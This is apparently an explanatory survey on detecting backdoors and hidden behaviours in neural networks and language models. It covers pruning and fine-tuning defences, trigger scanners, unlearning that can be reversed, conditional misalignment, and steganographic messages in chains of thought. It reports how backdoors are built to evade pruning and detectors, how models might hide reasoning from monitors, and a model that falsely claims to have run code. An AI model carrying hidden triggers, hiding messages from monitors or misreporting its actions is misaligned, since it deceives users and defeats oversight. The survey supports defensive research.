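Earlier work on traffic signs had found that triggers activate neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues saw the same in networks that recognise faces and spoken digits. This suggested that a defender could protect a network without knowing the trigger, by removing every neuron that clean inputs hardly activate.

The defender runs the network on clean inputs and records the average output of each neuron in one of the later layers. They then remove neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest average, until accuracy has dropped by more than a set amount (4% in the experiments).

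Pruning first removes neurons that respond to neither clean inputs nor the trigger, and nothing changes. It then removes neurons that only the trigger activates, and the backdoor fails while accuracy holds. Finally it removes neurons needed for ordinary inputs, accuracy falls, and the defender stops. The backdoors failed once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone. A defender can't tell when the backdoor fails, because accuracy on clean inputs hardly changes until later.

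Pruning lowered the trigger's success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs, where the trigger was a sticky note on the sign.

Liu and colleagues then built networks in which the backdoor used the same neurons as the normal task. About 84% of the neurons in the face network's last convolutional layer were now inactive on both clean and triggered pictures, so pruning removed those first and left the backdoor intact. By the time the backdoor began to fail, accuracy on ordinary faces was below 23%.

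The final method prunes the network and then *fine-tunes* it, which means training it a little further, here on clean examples. The table shows how often the trigger still worked. For traffic signs, any wrong answer counts as the trigger working.

| Network | Backdoor's neurons | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Separate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
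| Faces | Shared | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | Separate | 77% | 44% | 2% |
| Spoken digits | Shared | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Separate | 99% | 92% | 29% |
| Traffic signs | Shared | 90% | 42% | 37% |

Fine-tuning on clean examples can't change a neuron that those examples never activate, but pruning removes such neurons. If the backdoor shares neurons with the network's normal task, fine-tuning does change them. This explanation doesn't fit the face network, where the backdoor used separate neurons and fine-tuning alone was enough. Perhaps clean faces at least slightly activated some of those neurons. Combining pruning with fine-tuning lowered accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.2 percentage points.

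### Finding triggers in language models

Inactive neurons are a weaker sign of hidden behaviour in current language models, whose neurons almost never output exactly zero. The trigger may also be a topic or a way of framing a question rather than a fixed object. Researchers therefore mostly look for the trigger itself, or for traces the model retains from learning it.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses three signs of a backdoor. A backdoored model tends to reproduce pieces of the data that installed the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. The trigger also draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and makes the output much more predictable. Finally, part of the trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

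According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the backdoor made models write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

The scanner depends on models reciting the right data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked this on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence that it had memorised such data.

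Their own method trains a second model to copy the suspect's activations on about ten thousand ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. The two models therefore differ most on prompts close to the trigger. One of the models they tested quotes the villain Voldemort when a user is obsessively enthusiastic about Harry Potter. For this model, the difference on trigger prompts was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, compared with about 4 for near misses. Another model slanted its answers only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. For that model the figures were 7 and 4, so the trigger would be much easier to overlook.

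Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for triggers without running the suspect model at all. The method needs the original model, from which somebody made the suspect by fine-tuning, and a few clean fine-tuned versions for comparison. For each token k, it measures how strongly the change in the weights, ΔW, acts on the token's usual activations, xₖ:

z(k) = (size of ΔW xₖ − its average for clean models) / (its standard deviation for clean models).

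The comparison with clean models is essential because even two unrelated clean versions largely agree on which tokens have large values (a correlation of 0.78). On two small models, the token with the highest z belonged to the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors. An early version of the method flagged two of six clean models, but it flagged none after Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size. An attacker who knows the method can train a backdoor that escapes it.

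Khilar also reset all the weights that the method reads to their original values, and the trigger still worked 97% of the time, so the weights that revealed the trigger were not necessary for the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found something similar in models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. So a tester who removes a suspicious part and sees no change can't conclude that the model has no backdoor, even if they know the trigger.

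Some searches need no access to the weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested one that feeds a model's outputs back to it as prompts. Across six backdoored models, 2.16% of iterations found a trigger, while 0.17% on clean models gave a false alarm. If these rates held for every model and iteration, 100 iterations would find a trigger in about 89% of backdoored models and raise a false alarm on about 16% of clean ones. However, the search found nothing in one of the six models, so running it for longer may not help with every backdoor.

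A search may also find a trigger that nobody planted. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), most of the recovered triggers were garbled strings unrelated to the original triggers, but on average their success rate was less than 5% below that of the originals. A string like this is evidence of a planted backdoor only if the same search usually fails on clean models.

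### Weak triggers and natural ones

Most of these results come from backdoors that work nearly every time. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme called TrojAI to test backdoor detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes four detectors that perfectly separated language models with backdoors from those without when the triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the detectors' results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. In an earlier round on question answering, however, less reliable triggers made little difference.

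Complicated triggers can also be hard to detect. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), two detectors that look for unusual activations recognised a simple trigger but did little better than chance on one that depended on context. A method that doesn't rely on activation patterns was nearly perfect on both.

Clean networks can also have triggers. A network may learn a shortcut, such as treating grass as a sign of cows, which Reese and colleagues call a *natural trojan*. One clean image classifier performed very differently on military facilities when the pictures were taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. Detectors often flagged clean networks with such weaknesses. These flags are false alarms if the question is whether somebody planted a backdoor, but the networks do behave differently on certain inputs.

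Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, offer a test for hidden behaviours that works whether or not anyone planted them. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a behaviour but let only a small share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some narrow context quickly learns to show it more widely, while other models learn it much more slowly. Their measure is

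recovery = score when a share p of the weights can change / score when all of them can.

One of their test cases was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it could not have run. Their ordinary test prompts did not reveal this, and earlier researchers had found it only through a large automated search. With 5% of the weights free to change, recovery was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the search had not found.

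Kane and colleagues also trained five models with hidden behaviours and five controls. Ten prompting methods failed to tell the two groups apart, but limited fine-tuning succeeded. The tester has to suspect the behaviour but doesn't have to know the trigger. The share of weights trained also matters, because the model learns nothing if it is too small, and every model learns the behaviour if it is too large.

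A tester who doesn't know which behaviour to look for has a harder job. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat and in 58% with the best extra tool. It knew that every model had a hidden behaviour and could name ten candidate behaviours, so these figures don't show how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

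### Abilities that training suppresses

Developers sometimes use *unlearning* to try to make a trained model forget dangerous or private material. The model then fails questions about the material, but the knowledge may still be in its weights.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) compared unlearning biology with never learning it. The researchers trained small models on Wikipedia. One model learned biology and then went through unlearning, while another never saw the articles on biology and related subjects. The researchers then taught both models biology until they matched a model trained on it from the start. The unlearned model needed 13 million tokens of biology text, and the other needed 92 million.

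They also trained a model to store most of what it learned from biology texts in a reserved set of neurons and attention heads, then deleted them. This model also needed 92 million tokens. Removing parts can therefore remove knowledge thoroughly, at least when training has confined the knowledge to them.

The gap seems to grow with model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a model with 1.8 billion weights needed one-thirteenth as many tokens to recover from unlearning as to learn material that the researchers had removed word by word from its training data.

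*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) objects that a relearning test can itself teach the model the missing material, so recovery alone doesn't prove that anything was still there. The comparison by Shilov and colleagues largely answers this objection, because both models were retrained on the same material and one needed seven times as much retraining as the other.

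Recovery is harder to explain away when the fine-tuning data is unrelated to the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) and *Erase or Hide?* (2025) both found that fine-tuning on harmless data could bring back forgotten material. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) suggests a reason. It found that unrelated fine-tuning moved a network's weights almost straight back toward where they were before unlearning. Unlearning had probably moved the weights only a short distance from values at which the network still had the knowledge. No method tested in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), including the one it proposes, withstood fine-tuning.

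This kind of dormancy differs from a backdoor because further training can bring the ability back even if no prompt does. A tester could try every possible prompt on the finished model and still miss the ability without training the model further.

Safety training can also leave behind a behaviour that particular prompts can still trigger. Earlier work had found that models trained to write insecure code often become hostile or dishonest on unrelated subjects. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions at most 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled the code examples, the figure was 22.3%, even though insecure code made up only a fifth of the training data.

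Nobody chose that format as a trigger. The bad examples looked different from the good ones, so the model could learn to behave badly only when a prompt resembled the bad examples. Another model, trained partly on recipes for poisonous fish dishes, gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip and never when the user was bored on a road trip.

Further training on good examples didn't reliably remove the problem. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. The models then passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when prompts resembled code. A developer who knows what the bad examples looked like can add similar cues to the tests, but one who bought or downloaded the model usually can't.

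Microsoft notes that planted backdoors can also survive safety training, citing earlier experiments by Anthropic. Some newer methods weaken them even when the trigger is unknown, but Reese and colleagues still describe complete removal as unsolved.

### Messages in idle-looking text

A seemingly pointless sentence in a chain of thought could also carry a hidden message in its wording. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski et al., 2025) tested how well leading models could do this. Under ordinary conditions, the models could not pass even short messages in their outputs without a monitor noticing. They sometimes succeeded with extra help, such as private space to work in. They also showed some ability to encode their reasoning on a simple problem, but could rarely hide it inside another task. Models released since then can probably do at least as well.

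Ordinary prose can hide messages. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) showed that a model with 8 billion weights is enough to conceal one passage in another that reads naturally. But people designed that procedure, so the result is not evidence that models hide messages unprompted.

How a tester could detect a message depends on who is meant to read it. If the model uses the message to reach its own answer, deleting or rewording the text should change that answer. Lanham and colleagues' rewording test is based on this idea. If the message is for another model, this test would miss it, because the first model's answer doesn't depend on it. The tester would have to compare what the other model does after reading the original text with what it does after reading a reworded copy.

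Missing reasoning may be a better warning sign than idle text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to score correct answers to hard problems from 0 to 4 on whether a reader can follow the reasoning and whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer. If a model solves a hard problem without writing out the necessary steps, it could have encoded them in a hidden message or done the calculation inside the network, as with filler tokens.

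### How often a flagged part is guilty

Even a good test mostly flags innocent parts if few parts hide anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 quiet part in 10,000 hides a behaviour. A test flags 90% of those parts and 5% of the rest. Among a million quiet parts:

| | Parts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a behaviour | 100 | 90 |
| Hides nothing | 999,900 | 49,995 |

Of the 50,085 parts the test flags, 90 hide a behaviour. A flagged part therefore has about a 0.18% chance of hiding one, which is still very low, though it is 18 times the chance before the test.

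Catching more of the parts that hide a behaviour would hardly help. Even if the test flagged all 100 of them, only 0.20% of flagged parts would hide a behaviour. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.01% instead would raise that share to 47%. But to show that the rate is that low, by the rule of three, the test would have to produce no false alarms on about 30,000 parts with no hidden behaviour.

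The published tests are much smaller. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is a good result, but the true rate could still be as high as 20%. Thirteen models are too few to distinguish that from a rate of 0.1%. If 1 model in 1,000 had a backdoor (another invented figure), a flagged model would actually have one 0.4% of the time at a false-alarm rate of 20%, and 47% of the time at a rate of 0.1%.

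A second test would also help if its errors were independent of the first test's. With the same invented rates, a part flagged by both tests would hide a behaviour about 3% of the time, and a part flagged by three tests about 37%. But different tests can make the same mistake. A natural trojan, for example, may set off several detectors. *SpecGuard* (2026) raises an alarm when a model's output differs too much from what a smaller model predicts. Most of its false alarms are on short answers, and another detector that measures predictability might have trouble with the same answers.

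Knowing where the artifact came from can change the starting odds that a quiet part hides a behaviour. If tampered training data meant that 1 quiet part in 100 hid one, about 15% of the parts flagged by the original test would be hiding one.

The strongest evidence is an input that reliably produces the behaviour. If removing the part stops the input from producing the behaviour, and putting the part back restores it, the part is involved, however rare such parts are. The tester should also try the input on comparable clean models. If they show the behaviour too, a planted backdoor is less likely, because the models may all have learned the same shortcut from ordinary data.
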